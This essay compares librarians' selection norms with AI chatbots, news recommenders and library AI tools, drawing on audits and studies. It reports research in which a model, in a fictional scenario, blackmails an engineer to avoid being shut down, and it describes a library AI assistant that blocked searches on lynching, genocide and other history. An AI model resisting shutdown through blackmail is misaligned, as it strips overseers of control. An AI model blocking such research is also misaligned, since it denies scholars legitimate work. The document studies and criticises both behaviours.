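Both companies have tested whether their models are fair on political subjects. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side better than the other, and refusing without good reason.

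*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that GPT-5 showed little bias on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts affected the models more than strongly charged conservative ones. According to the article, outsiders cannot evaluate the findings because OpenAI said too little about how it wrote and categorised the prompts. The liberal prompts could therefore have had a larger effect simply because they were more provocative.

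Anthropic's test, from November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contains the same request written from opposite political sides, and a grading model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94% of the pairs. By the grader's assessment, only 28% of Sonnet 4.5's answers acknowledged opposing views, partly because some prompts were requests for persuasive essays, where a user wouldn't expect much of the other side.

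These results show the difference between equal service and balance. A model can write equally excellent essays for a conservative and a socialist without either reader learning anything about the other's reasons. A library has both essays on the shelf, so either reader might come across the one she didn't ask for.

Matched-pair tests also suit disputes about values better than disputes about facts. Suppose again that 90% of reliable sources say the pool needs a new roof and 10% say a repair would be enough. One user asks a model for the case for a new roof, and another asks for the case for a repair. The model will look even-handed if it gives both users equally confident answers, but biased if it tells the second user how little support the repair has, even though that answer follows the principle of due weight.

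In both tests, a company designed the questions, chose the grader and evaluated its own models. The results would be more convincing if an outside body used the same prompts with its own graders. Librarians could write the prompts for factual disputes and set the expected weights in advance.

### Whether training on reasons carries over to new cases

Training examples based on a curator's code could never cover every subject, so a model trained on them would have to generalise. The most detailed evidence on such generalisation comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments at Anthropic on serious misconduct by AI agents, not on curation. In one fictional scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

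The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted very similar temptations. This reduced its misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons for resisting, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this training, it fell to about 1%.

In another set of examples, the *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice in keeping with Anthropic's constitution. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations had the same effect as training on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

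Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. Claude reread each draft alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%.

Other experiments trained models on made-up documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the reduction persisted after later reinforcement learning. Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from conversations. Those that remembered the text better also tended to behave better, so they were doing more than reciting it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, which suggests that they had not fully adopted the character. A model might describe ALA's criteria perfectly but choose sources by some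 other standard.

Kutasov and colleagues also give an example of training that did not carry over to new situations. After training on scenarios like the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A high score on cases that resemble the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the principle.

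Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods generalise much better than others on certain tests of older models, and they warned that the methods might become less effective as models improve. Lindsey was writing seven months later, with experience of newer models, so I would give that judgement more weight about what usually happens and use the experiments as a guide to what to try.

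It is also hard to confirm that a model has learned the right reasons. The reasons in the training examples were explanations written for users, not the model's private reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a chatbot said it had left out a source because the source was inaccurate, the developer would need to test that explanation, perhaps by correcting the source's errors and seeing whether the chatbot then included it.

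### Teaching a code that has no weights

Anthropic's researchers were able to have Claude compare each answer with a section of the constitution because the right answer was fairly clear in most of their scenarios. Blackmail, for example, is wrong under almost any reading. The ALA's list of selection criteria has no weights, so a model trained only on the list would have to get them from somewhere else, such as its earlier training. Different models might then apply different standards, as happened in the Wikipedia experiment even though the models were given the same policy.

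The developer could supply the missing information through decided cases, but they would have to be the right ones. Suppose a librarian scores a book by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets:

- If one book meets all the criteria that another meets and more, the decision teaches the model nothing about the weights.
- If a committee chooses a history of swimming pools (authority, depth and relevance to the community) over a thriller (user appeal and patron requests), then authority + depth + relevance > appeal + requests.
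- If it also chooses a much-requested cookbook over an authoritative monograph that nobody has asked for, and the books are otherwise equal, then requests > authority.

The last two decisions imply that depth and relevance together outweigh appeal. So the committee should prefer a thorough local study to a book whose only merit is appeal, even though it has never compared two such books. The developer can leave that comparison out of training and use it as a test.

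This formalizes Mowshowitz's complaint about examples with obvious answers. A few dozen hard cases could reduce the uncertainty about the weights considerably, whereas a thousand easy ones would not reduce it at all. If the committee's later decisions contradicted the prediction, either its members were inconsistent or the weights depend on the circumstances. The latter is quite likely, since the ALA also tells librarians to consider what the collection already contains.

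The committee's reasons would help to tell these explanations apart. The majority and minority opinions that libraries write during reconsideration look like good training material by the standards of Kutasov and colleagues. But these cases are mostly about books that somebody wanted removed, so they offer little guidance on choosing among thousands of unobjectionable sources, which is what a search tool mostly does. To provide that guidance, librarians would have to write down why they passed over ordinary books, which they rarely need to do now.

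A developer should also keep whole subjects out of the training data and test the model on them. If the model learned from disputes about novels and local history, the test could use medicine and tax law, with librarians in those fields setting the answers. Minority opinions can help test whether the model recognizes close decisions. If it always agreed with the majority and expressed no doubt when the committee split three to two, it would have learned the verdicts but not how close they were.

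## How closely human curators follow their own codes

A model trained on librarians' past decisions would also learn how they depart from their code. Those departures are hard to see, because a librarian who avoids a book for fear of complaints leaves the same gap on the shelf as one who had no money for it, though Asheim would call only the first a censor. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by interviewing librarians, checking library catalogues and posing as readers.

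### Books that librarians decide not to buy

The best-known interviews are in Marjorie Fiske's *Book Selection and Censorship*, first published in 1959. California had been through loyalty oaths and attacks on school textbooks, and its librarians wanted to know whether outside pressure was affecting what they bought. Fiske's team interviewed 156 librarians and 48 school administrators in 26 communities (Latham, 2014, *Heat, Humility, and Hubris*). Nearly half the people interviewed firmly supported the freedom to read. But nearly two-thirds of the librarians recalled deciding against a book because it or its author might be considered controversial, and nearly a fifth habitually avoided such books.

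Believing in the code only partly helped librarians follow it. *Potential Collection Development Bias* (Harmeyer, 1995) cites another of Fiske's findings, that 40% of firm supporters of the freedom to read sometimes took controversy into account, especially if they could find a more respectable reason for leaving a book out. A long list of selection criteria without weights makes such a reason easy to find. The Cato Institute quotes the librarian Will Manley as saying, "when we censor books, we use the term selection".

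The sociologist Talcott Parsons noticed that Fiske's librarians were restricting their collections without much public pressure to do so. He attributed this partly to most of them being women, an explanation that Latham rejects as sexist. Latham also criticises the evidence because interviewers took notes by hand or wrote them up from memory, the original data have never been found, and Fiske did not define restrictive selection. One reviewer objected that librarians who turned down *Peyton Place*, a racy novel of little literary merit, counted as restrictive. The two-thirds may therefore include people who thought they were applying a standard of quality.

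Recent surveys of American school librarians show that the habit persists. In School Library Journal's *Censorship Attempts Will Have a Long-lasting Impact on School Library Collections*, 97% said they weigh the effect of controversial subject matter when they buy books, and nearly a third did so often or always. A careful librarian might weigh the controversy and still buy the book, keeping its reviews on file. *Are Public School Libraries Accomplishing Their Mission?* (McCluskey, 2023) cites more direct evidence from a 2022 poll by the same magazine, in which 33% said that parents' possible reaction had stopped them from buying a book, and 22% said the same of administrators or the school board.

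The share of high school librarians who named sexual content as a reason for not buying a book rose from 60% in 2022 to 75% in 2023, according to School Library Journal. Some of those decisions were probably sound, because age suitability is a legitimate criterion in a school. Others are harder to defend. A Missouri librarian quoted in the journal's *Book Challenges Are Having a Chilling Effect on School Librarians Nationwide* buys some books about young people coming to terms with their sexuality but none with LGBTQIA+ romance, a rule that excludes a whole category without considering the individual books.

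People may not admit such decisions, or even recognise them, so purchases are a useful check. Slungaard Mumma (2024), in *Politics and Children's Books*, studied the online catalogues of 6,631 public school libraries. In October 2022, she searched the high schools' catalogues for 65 recent young adult titles with LGBTQ+ content (Brookings, *Politics and school libraries*). She compared schools in districts that had faced book challenges the year before with other schools, adjusting for how many older titles of this kind each library already had.

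Schools in the challenged districts were 0.55 percentage points less likely to own any given new title, a 55% drop from the average of about 1%. Over the whole list, a library with the average rate would own about 0.65 new titles, and one with the lower rate would own about 0.29. The estimate is based on 82 schools in 43 challenged districts, which may have differed from the others in other ways. But it fits what librarians report about themselves, and it suggests that a challenge to one book can affect purchases of unchallenged books.

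### Checking the shelves for balance

Harmeyer tested the balance of library collections in California by counting their holdings of eight books about abortion. Ten judges, five from each side of the dispute, rated the books on a scale from very pro-life to very pro-choice. Four were rated pro-choice, three pro-life and one neutral. Harmeyer then used a shared catalogue to find which academic and public libraries owned them in November 1992.

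Harmeyer's counts show that these libraries held the pro-choice books about 2.4 times as often as the pro-life books, with averages of about 101 and 42 holdings per title. He concluded that they were three times as likely to hold the pro-choice books, but he was comparing total holdings, 403 against 126, for four pro-choice titles and three pro-life ones. Comparing per title is fairer, and it also changes his other main result, that religious academic libraries were more balanced. They had 22 pro-life holdings and 15 pro-choice ones, so per title they favoured the pro-life books by almost two to one, leaning nearly as far in the opposite direction. That result also depends on only 37 holdings.

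The books differed in more than their politics. One pro-life title was a manual of 99 ways to stop abortion, and another was about one activist's life. Three of the pro-choice titles looked at the activists or the movement behind the dispute. Libraries may have preferred journalism to manuals. Harmeyer also recognised that standard review magazines may overlook conservative books, which would make libraries less likely to acquire them, whatever the staff believed.

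McCluskey, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, made a similar check in 200 randomly chosen school districts. He picked books with contrasting views of race and American history and labelled them liberal or conservative. Of 348 schools with searchable catalogues, 178 had none of the books. Another 133 had only liberal ones, 16 had only conservative ones, and 21 had at least one of each. *Stamped: Racism, Antiracism, and You* was available in 135 schools, while *Woke Racism*, which argues against the view of racism in books like *Stamped*, was available in one.

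That comparison exaggerates the gap, as McCluskey partly concedes. *Stamped* is for readers aged 12 to 18, and its publisher had arranged to give schools free digital copies. *Woke Racism* is for adults and came out a year later. *Stamped from the Beginning*, a 590-page book for adults, is a closer match, and 28 schools had it. It sold less well on Amazon than *Woke Racism* when McCluskey checked, but it had been in print five years longer. These differences probably explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

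Reviews may explain another part. *Booklist*, a review magazine published by ALA, had reviewed every liberal title on McCluskey's list, apparently all favourably, but only one of the conservative titles, and that one unfavourably. A librarian who conscientiously followed the criterion of attention from critics could therefore build a one-sided collection without any political motive. Reviewers act much like the retrieval stage of a search engine, because a librarian is unlikely to choose a book she has never heard of. McCluskey concludes that librarians looking for diverse viewpoints should give little weight to reviews or popularity, but that would also remove two of the checks on a book's quality.

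Publishing output can also distort such counts. If publishers issue three books for teenagers on one side of a question for every one on the other, a library that chose among them at random would hold them in about the same ratio. To find bias in selection, a researcher would need to compare the library's holdings with the suitable books available. The choice of titles to search for can also skew the counts. The Free Press's *The Truth About Banned Books* searched the catalogues of 35 large districts, covering more than 4,600 schools, after several students complained that their libraries were one-sided. A reporter who starts from such a complaint can easily pick titles that confirm it. A fixed rule, such as taking every book on a subject above a certain level of sales and matching them by reading age, would leave less room for this.

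Slungaard Mumma used longer lists, with 100 older LGBTQ+ titles for high schools alone, and asked how holdings varied with local politics. High school libraries in communities one standard deviation more conservative than average were 4.0 percentage points (about 13%) less likely than average to have any given LGBTQ+ title and 3.2 points (about 20%) less likely to have any given title on race or racism. Such a community is more conservative than roughly 84% of communities, if political leanings follow a bell curve. Libraries in conservative areas also had more Christian fiction.

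Yet at least 94% of high school libraries had a title from each of the lists on LGBTQ+ subjects, race and abortion, even in the most conservative areas. Librarians seem to adjust the number of books on a subject to local opinion but rarely leave the subject out. That is fairly close to what ALA asks for, since balance need not mean equal amounts. But it doesn't settle McCluskey's complaint, because a library can cover race with several books that all take the same side.

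### A dangerous question at the reference desk

In 1976, Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, tested a different part of librarians' ethics. *Information Ethics, A Philosophical Approach* (2003) recounts that he visited six public and seven academic libraries, tried to seem of questionable character, and asked for material on making a bomb that could blow up a house. None of the librarians refused on ethical grounds. Hauptman thought they had put their professional role ahead of their responsibility to society.

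Robert Dowd published a similar test in 1989 with a question about freebasing cocaine. In 2001, researchers described another in Slovenian public libraries that included a question about suicide. Neither test found that librarians routinely turned people away.

Unlike Fiske's librarians, these librarians were mostly following their code, which promises to answer everyone without bias. There are good reasons for that promise. Many people who ask alarming questions are students, novelists or worried relatives. A librarian who refuses people who look suspicious will also refuse some because of their race or clothes, and the 2006 audit of emailed questions showed that librarians' service can vary with the sender's name. But librarians still have the ordinary duty not to help someone commit murder. If a person's behaviour gives real evidence of a plan to hurt someone, the harm principle would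 justify refusing.

The experiment can't show what the librarians were thinking. Some may have acted on principle, while others may have answered out of habit or assumed that Hauptman was harmless. He later wrote, in an introduction to a collection on library ethics, that there had been almost nothing in the literature on the subject before his test.

Surveys cited in *Ethical Issues in Reference* found that knowledge of the code was still patchy. In one, a third of respondents consciously applied the code at work at least once a month. In another, 57% of library managers were unfamiliar with it or only somewhat familiar. Librarians may follow its norms anyway because they learned them from colleagues, but a developer who read the code would learn only part of what the profession does.

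A chatbot's developer faces the same conflict on a larger scale, because the developer's rule applies to everyone who types a similar request, whereas a librarian judges one visitor. If a million people ask and one in 100,000 means harm, ten of them are dangerous. A chatbot can also write instructions and correct a user's mistakes, which is more help than a librarian gives by pointing to a shelf. For requests like Hauptman's, the developer should therefore depart from librarians' practice and limit the help by subject, whoever is asking. For ordinary controversial subjects, such as the politics of policing, the librarians' presumption in favour of answering is much more attractive.

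### Demand and quality in public libraries

Fiske's interviews also covered a long-running dispute over whether public libraries should buy what people ask for or what librarians consider good. Of the 69 public librarians in the study, more than half thought their main job was to meet the public's requests. Only five were committed to choosing books for their value, and the rest took a mixed view. Latham reports that the librarians who restricted controversial books were usually those who favored meeting public demand. A cautious librarian can cite demand as a democratic reason for not buying a book that few people have requested and some would hate.

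Baltimore County Public Library in Maryland became the best-known example of demand-led buying under its director, Charles Robinson. It bought many copies of popular books and tracked loans closely. Nora Rawlinson, who ran its book selection, defended the approach in a 1981 article, *Give 'Em What They Want!* She argued partly that it is unfair for a librarian to spend taxpayers' money on worthy books that suit her own tastes but that nobody borrows.

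Critics such as Murray Bob, who published *The Case for Quality Book Selection* in 1982, wanted librarians to keep using their judgement. The arguments against relying on demand are that demand partly reflects publishers' advertising, that shops already sell the bestsellers, and that readers can't request a book they have never heard of. A public library may be the only place where someone without much money can find a book that sells poorly.

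The disagreement is easier to resolve for some purchases than for others. Suppose 60 people are waiting for a thriller and each keeps it for three weeks. One copy would take 180 weeks to serve them all, ten copies would take 18 weeks, and 20 copies would take nine. Most of the gain comes from the first ten copies. The next ten save the last readers nine weeks, but the library could have bought ten other books instead. A library that counted only loans might still prefer the thriller, because all 20 copies would be on loan for those nine weeks.

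This resembles the argument over engagement, with loans in place of clicks. Loans are better evidence in one way, since someone who joins a waiting list and travels to the library has probably thought more about the choice than someone who taps on a post. Demand-led buying also doesn't separate readers from one another, because a fan of thrillers might still notice the history books on the shelves.

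The critics' point about advertising is stronger against a feed than against a library, because a feed helps to create the tastes it then measures, as in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument about adaptive preferences. Publishers created some of the demand that Baltimore County measured, but the library did not run their advertising campaigns. The best defence of demand-led buying is that taxpayers have a claim on how a public library spends their money. That defence is also weaker for a feed, since an advertising-funded company follows demand largely for its own revenue.

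### Editors and algorithms choosing the news

No comparable experiment has compared librarians with a recommender, but *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) compared editors with an algorithm on Apple News, an app with more than 85 million monthly users. Its editors choose the Top Stories from 100 to 200 pitches a day, while an algorithm fills the Trending Stories section. Bandy and Diakopoulos first checked that the trending list was essentially the same for everyone, then recorded both lists for 62 days.

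| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories collected | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Share from the most common source | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share from the three most common sources | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Evenness of sources, from 0 to 1 | 0.780 | 0.689 |
| Average time on display | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |

The evenness score is the entropy of the mix of sources divided by its maximum possible value, so a score of 1 would mean that every source appeared equally often. The editors spread their choices more evenly, even though both sections drew on a similar number of sources (87 and 83). Their headlines were also more often about subjects such as health care, immigration and Brexit, while the trending headlines featured more celebrities.

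These figures favour human curation, but they have limits. Ten publishers still supplied 56% of the editors' stories. A list with many sources can also be politically one-sided, and *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news recommender, warns against treating diversity of publishers or categories as diversity of ideology. Bandy and Diakopoulos could not see what people read, so they could not tell whether the editors' choices broadened anyone's reading. The comparison is also weak, because the algorithm was built to find trending stories, and a company could build one that spreads its choices among sources.

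*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) describes a field experiment that measured reading on a large German news site. Between December 2017 and May 2018, the site randomly gave visitors one of two versions of its home page. In one, an editor chose the order of all the articles. In the other, an algorithm filled the fourth position with an article from the category that the visitor seemed most likely to click on. The algorithm chose from about 80 articles that editors had already put on the page, so editors still controlled which articles were available.

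Across all visits, the algorithm got 1.1% fewer clicks in that position than the editor. When the researchers compared each person's visits only with that person's other visits, the algorithm got about 4% more. The two results differ largely because the algorithm knew little about new or occasional visitors. The editor did better with people who had three or fewer earlier visits, while the algorithm got 18.5% more clicks from people with around 50. The editor also did better on days with surprising news.

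Personalisation increased clicks, but it also made people's reading more concentrated. Claussen and colleagues measured concentration by squaring the share of each person's clicks in each news category and adding up the squares. Someone who divides her clicks 50, 30 and 20% between politics, sport and finance scores 0.38, while a split of 80, 10 and 10% scores 0.66. The effect grew as people kept visiting and was strongest among those who had read narrowly to begin with.

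However, the editors watched the traffic figures closely, and the categories they put on the home page were largely the ones readers clicked on. The experiment therefore compared a personalised page with a shared page chosen by people who cared about audience numbers. This is quite different from comparing engagement with a professional code.

The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten had better results. In *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) report a month-long test in which personalisation made up 20% of each article's ranking score. Readers clicked more, scrolled less and spent longer on the articles they opened. They also read a wider variety of articles and relied less on the most popular ones.

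The two sites changed different things and measured diversity differently. Suppose two readers of a shared front page both open the same three articles, on politics, sport and culture. After personalisation, one opens three politics articles and the other opens three sport articles. Together they now read six different articles instead of three, but each reads about one subject instead of three. This effect can't fully explain Aftenposten's results, because Holzleitner and colleagues also report more diverse exposure and reading. That may be because 80% of the score stayed outside the recommender's control.

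Some older tests that Holzleitner and colleagues review suggest that news sites can apply editorial values without losing much accuracy or revenue. A Dutch financial newspaper adjusted its recommendations to favour newer articles in a ten-day test with about 1,100 readers. The recommendations became more diverse and were no less accurate. A popular news app in Japan found that poor articles often got many clicks but that people didn't finish them. When it recommended only high-quality articles, using a standard that experts helped define, its advertisements got more clicks and produced more sales. Combining editors' standards with personal data looks better supported than using either alone, at least for commercial news sites.

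### What public trust can show

If curators often depart from their codes, this has hardly hurt their reputation. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2017, 78% of American adults said that public libraries help them find trustworthy and reliable information. The American Alliance of Museums reported in 2021 that Americans trusted museums more than any other source it asked about except friends and family.

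This trust may not come from the codes, since people can trust an institution for many reasons. Libraries are free, their staff are usually helpful, and neither libraries nor museums depend on keeping visitors looking at a screen. A researcher writing in Scientific American found that the public library offered common ground in an Appalachian community where 75% of voters had chosen Donald Trump. That may reflect the library's value as a place to meet rather than any judgement about its books. Surveys of parents for Book Riot's *Parental Perceptions of Public and School Libraries, 2025 Edition* (2025) ask about matters such as a child's safety in the library, which parents can judge without knowing how the librarian chose the collection.

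Readers' trust in a library is especially poor evidence about self-censorship, because they rarely notice a book that the library never bought. A survey could test the norms more directly by giving some people their library's selection policy, giving others the policy and an audit of the library's holdings on a disputed subject, and comparing how much each group trusts the library. If trust were much lower among those who saw the audit, that would suggest the library's good reputation depends partly on people assuming that it follows its policy.

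## What audits and case reports show about AI systems in use

An auditor can check a chatbot much as Harmeyer and McCluskey checked library catalogues, by choosing a list of queries and recording the responses. The audit covers the whole product, including its search tool and safety filters, so it can reveal failures that a test of the underlying model would miss, but it is less useful for identifying their cause.

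### News answers from four assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits of this kind with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding a judgement that the cited source did not make.

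| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raises the averages a lot. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant problem and 18% had a significant sourcing problem. Those figures are still high, so the EBU seems right that the trouble was general, but the headline figure of 45% doesn't describe any of the four products well.

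The sourcing results bear on the norm of provenance. Journalists marked an answer down if the cited page did not support it, if it cited nothing, or if it made false or uncheckable statements about where information came from. They rated whole answers, so their results look worse than those for citation recall, which scores each claim separately. If a chatbot's answers each make ten claims, and each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported by its source, a developer could report 98% recall even though about 18% of the answers contain at least one unsupported claim.

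One of Gemini's answers shows how far a claim can get from its original source. When Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio sketch as if it were reporting, added words to the quotation, and linked to a video from The Telegraph that contained none of the information. It also repeated a claim from Wikipedia without a link. Wikipedia attributed that claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in Le Monde, so readers could not trace the claim further without paying.

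Gemini's answer fails almost every step of ICOM's due diligence standard. Checking whether the citations supported the answer would have caught only some of these failures, since a correct quotation with a working link could have passed while still presenting a joke as news. The error also harms the source. In a separate BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news outlet less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

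Fewer answers failed on context, the criterion closest to balance. Journalists found that 14% lacked the information or perspectives a non-expert would need. But the failure rate depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, as did 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Each question had only about 90 answers, so a gap of a few points means little, but a 39-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

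Undisputed subjects could also be difficult. The question of how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar had a failure rate of 47%, probably because the count kept changing. A librarian would call that a failure of currency, not of balance. Newer sources would help with the earthquake question but would not settle how to describe Orbán.

The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. This is an improvement by the librarians' norm of access. The EBU sees it less favorably, because assistants may now answer questions they can't answer well. Besides answering or refusing, a reference librarian can say what she could not confirm and suggest where to look.

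The audit has some weaknesses as a measure of ordinary use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and most people don't ask for news that way. The request may have caused some sourcing failures, for example by leading Gemini to attribute things to Radio France. The journalists also worked for organisations with a stake in the result. In the same report, the EBU asks for more control over how AI companies use its members' work and for more prominent links to it.

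These figures also lack a human baseline. If the same journalists had rated newspaper articles or the first page of search results, they would have found problems there too, though probably fewer. Without that comparison, the audit can show that assistants fall short of a professional standard, but not that readers would do better elsewhere.

The journalists collected the answers before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the products have changed since then, so the percentages now mainly show what went wrong at the time. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% between its two rounds, although the project team revised its methods in between.

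According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. This is awkward because news questions go out of date. A question about astronauts stuck in space, for example, is no longer news once they come home. Auditors could keep half the questions the same to track changes in the products, and replace the other half each time.

### Where assistants send people in a university library

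An assistant's links matter as well as its text, because they affect which sources people read. In *Understanding Generative AI-mediated User Engagement with Academic Library Resources*, Kim and Stanislaw (2026) studied visitors to the online services of Drexel University's libraries between August 2023 and October 2025, using web analytics that recorded which website a visitor came from. Twenty AI platforms sent visitors to these services, and ChatGPT sent far more than any other.

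Three-quarters of the 9,753 visits from AI platforms went to Drexel's research repository, which holds work by its staff and students. Of those visits, 56% were to dissertations and theses and 20% to journal articles, though dissertations and theses make up only about an eighth of the repository's holdings.

Kim and Stanislaw suggest a technical explanation. Each dissertation is free to read and has its own page, a stable address and tidy catalogue data, all of which help a retrieval system. Licences restrict most of the library's 1.5 million other online resources to Drexel's students and staff, so an assistant often can't read them.

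By ALA's selection criteria, this result is mixed. A dissertation may be the most thorough source on a narrow subject, examiners have read it, and readers without a university login can open it. But the assistants seem to favour dissertations partly for reasons that have nothing to do with authority or depth. If the best study of how swimming pools affect public health is in a subscription journal, and a decent dissertation on the subject is free, the dissertation has an advantage unrelated to its quality. Jo and Gebru made the same complaint about training data that developers collected because it was plentiful.

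People who arrived from ChatGPT spent an average of 22 seconds per visit on the repository, compared with 34 seconds for those who came from Google and 127 seconds for those who came from the university's course website. In 22 seconds, a person can confirm that a document exists but can hardly check whether it supports an answer. The figure may leave out time spent reading a downloaded file, so it doesn't prove that people failed to check.

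Traffic from ChatGPT increased after OpenAI added a list of clickable sources in October 2024, and again after the release of GPT-5. It rose by 78% in September 2025 and by another 47% in October. Kim and Stanislaw think better citations may have helped, but acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove it. Students returning to their coursework in the autumn could also explain part of the rise.

AI platforms supplied only about 2% of the repository's visitors, and the data cover one university. The data also count only clicks, so they miss any answer that used a dissertation without anyone opening the link. To learn whether assistants favor dissertations, a researcher would need the same breakdown for visitors from Google, who may prefer them too.

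### A library search tool that blocked history

Libraries also buy AI tools, and one of these broke library norms more plainly than any general chatbot in the EBU study. In March 2025 Ex Libris, owned by Clarivate, added an AI Research Assistant to Summon, its search service for academic libraries. Within a week, librarians on a mailing list reported that searches for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre" produced an error message instead of results.

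Singley, who manages a circulation desk at a public school of science and mathematics in North Carolina, then tried other sensitive searches in a test version of the tool and describes the results in *We Couldn’t Generate an Answer for your Question*. "Lynching", "Rwandan genocide", "Armenian genocide", "Gaza war", "January 6" and "COVID-19" all failed. So did searches for most of the directors of *No Other Land*, an Oscar-winning documentary by Palestinian and Israeli filmmakers.

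Ex Libris first replied that the errors came from its AI supplier's safeguards, which it did not control. It suggested different wording, such as "tulsa black wall street". That helps only readers who already know the destroyed district by that name, and they need a research assistant less.

McKissock (2025) explains in *When AI Shadowbans Research* that the supplier's safeguard was a content filter in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The filter examined queries separately from the language model. *Guardrails don't fit with scholarship* quotes the librarian Aaron Tay, who thought companies selling such filters err on the side of caution because their customers want to avoid risk. The post also names three other research tools that did not block these topics, including one from EBSCO, a competitor, so a library product could evidently do without such a strict filter.

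Under ALA's norms, this was fairly clearly a restriction of access by subject, and many of the blocked subjects concerned violence against minorities. Pinnell-Stevens's old objections to web filters also applied, because in spring 2025 a library could neither review what the tool blocked nor unblock it. Nobody had removed a book, though, and readers could still find the sources through the library's ordinary, unpersonalised catalogue.

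Clarivate later conceded in *Guardrails for Responsible AI* that the filters could be over-sensitive. The company changed its settings, and searches about genocide and civil rights history began to return results, while requests for instructions on building weapons stayed blocked. Clarivate says the old settings suited the "initial needs" and that problems appeared as more people used the tools. More likely, the settings were always wrong for historians, and wider use made this visible.

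The company's design also weakens the case for a strict filter on queries. Clarivate instructs the model in its tools to rely only on scholarly sources, and says this greatly reduces the risk of harmful output. Someone who types "lynching" into such a tool will mostly get articles by historians. This is much safer than a general chatbot, which can write its own bomb-making instructions in reply to a request like Hauptman's.

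McKissock wrote on 8 September 2025 that the new settings had resolved the problem. Winona State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Research* reports a test on 24 September of the version in Primo, another Ex Libris product. "Genocide in Palestine" now worked, but "COVID-19" and "Gaza War" still failed, although "How many people have died of COVID 19?" and "War in Gaza" succeeded. The filter may not explain the remaining failures, since the tool might have handled short phrases badly, but a user would have seen the same blank result either way. The University of Aberdeen's *AI-Powered Searching with Primo Research Assistant* warns readers that filters may stop the tool from answering, so they know to try another way.

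Singley's published list of failures is good evidence that the fault existed, but it doesn't include the total number of attempts, so no one can use it to calculate a failure rate or reliably estimate how many readers encountered the fault. Singley was nearly certain that a student who saw the error would change topic without telling a librarian. If so, a reconsideration procedure would hardly have helped, because it starts only when someone objects. A better safeguard would be to run a few hundred searches on difficult subjects before switching the tool on and again after every update.

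### Schools that ask chatbots which books to remove

Some school officials have instead used AI to find material they want to exclude. In an early case in 2023, administrators in Mason City, Iowa, started with a list of commonly challenged books and narrowed it to those that had drawn complaints about sex, according to School Library Journal's *Iowa District Removes 19 Books*. They then used the wording of a new state law to ask ChatGPT whether each of those books in their collections contained a description or depiction of a sex act. They removed 19 books.

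The question had a right answer, unlike the question of whether a book is vulgar, but ChatGPT was not a reliable way to find it. Galecia Group recounts that when Popular Science repeated the process, the chatbot gave contradictory answers about the 19 books. Some of the answers Education Week (2023) received advised consulting educators before removing anything. The Intercept (2023) quotes Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent, who said the district would keep relying on its long-established procedure for reconsidering books. That procedure begins with a parent's complaint, but the district had removed the 19 books without one. ALA's Deborah Caldwell-Stone told Education Week that the district should have followed its own policy and consulted librarians.

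In September 2025, Kelly Jensen of Book Riot reported that a Texas district had used AI to generate a list of books to remove that included *To Kill a Mockingbird*, according to Scott-Hainchek (2025). Courier Texas (2025) described school boards across the state that were turning to AI because they were struggling to comply with a new law on library books.

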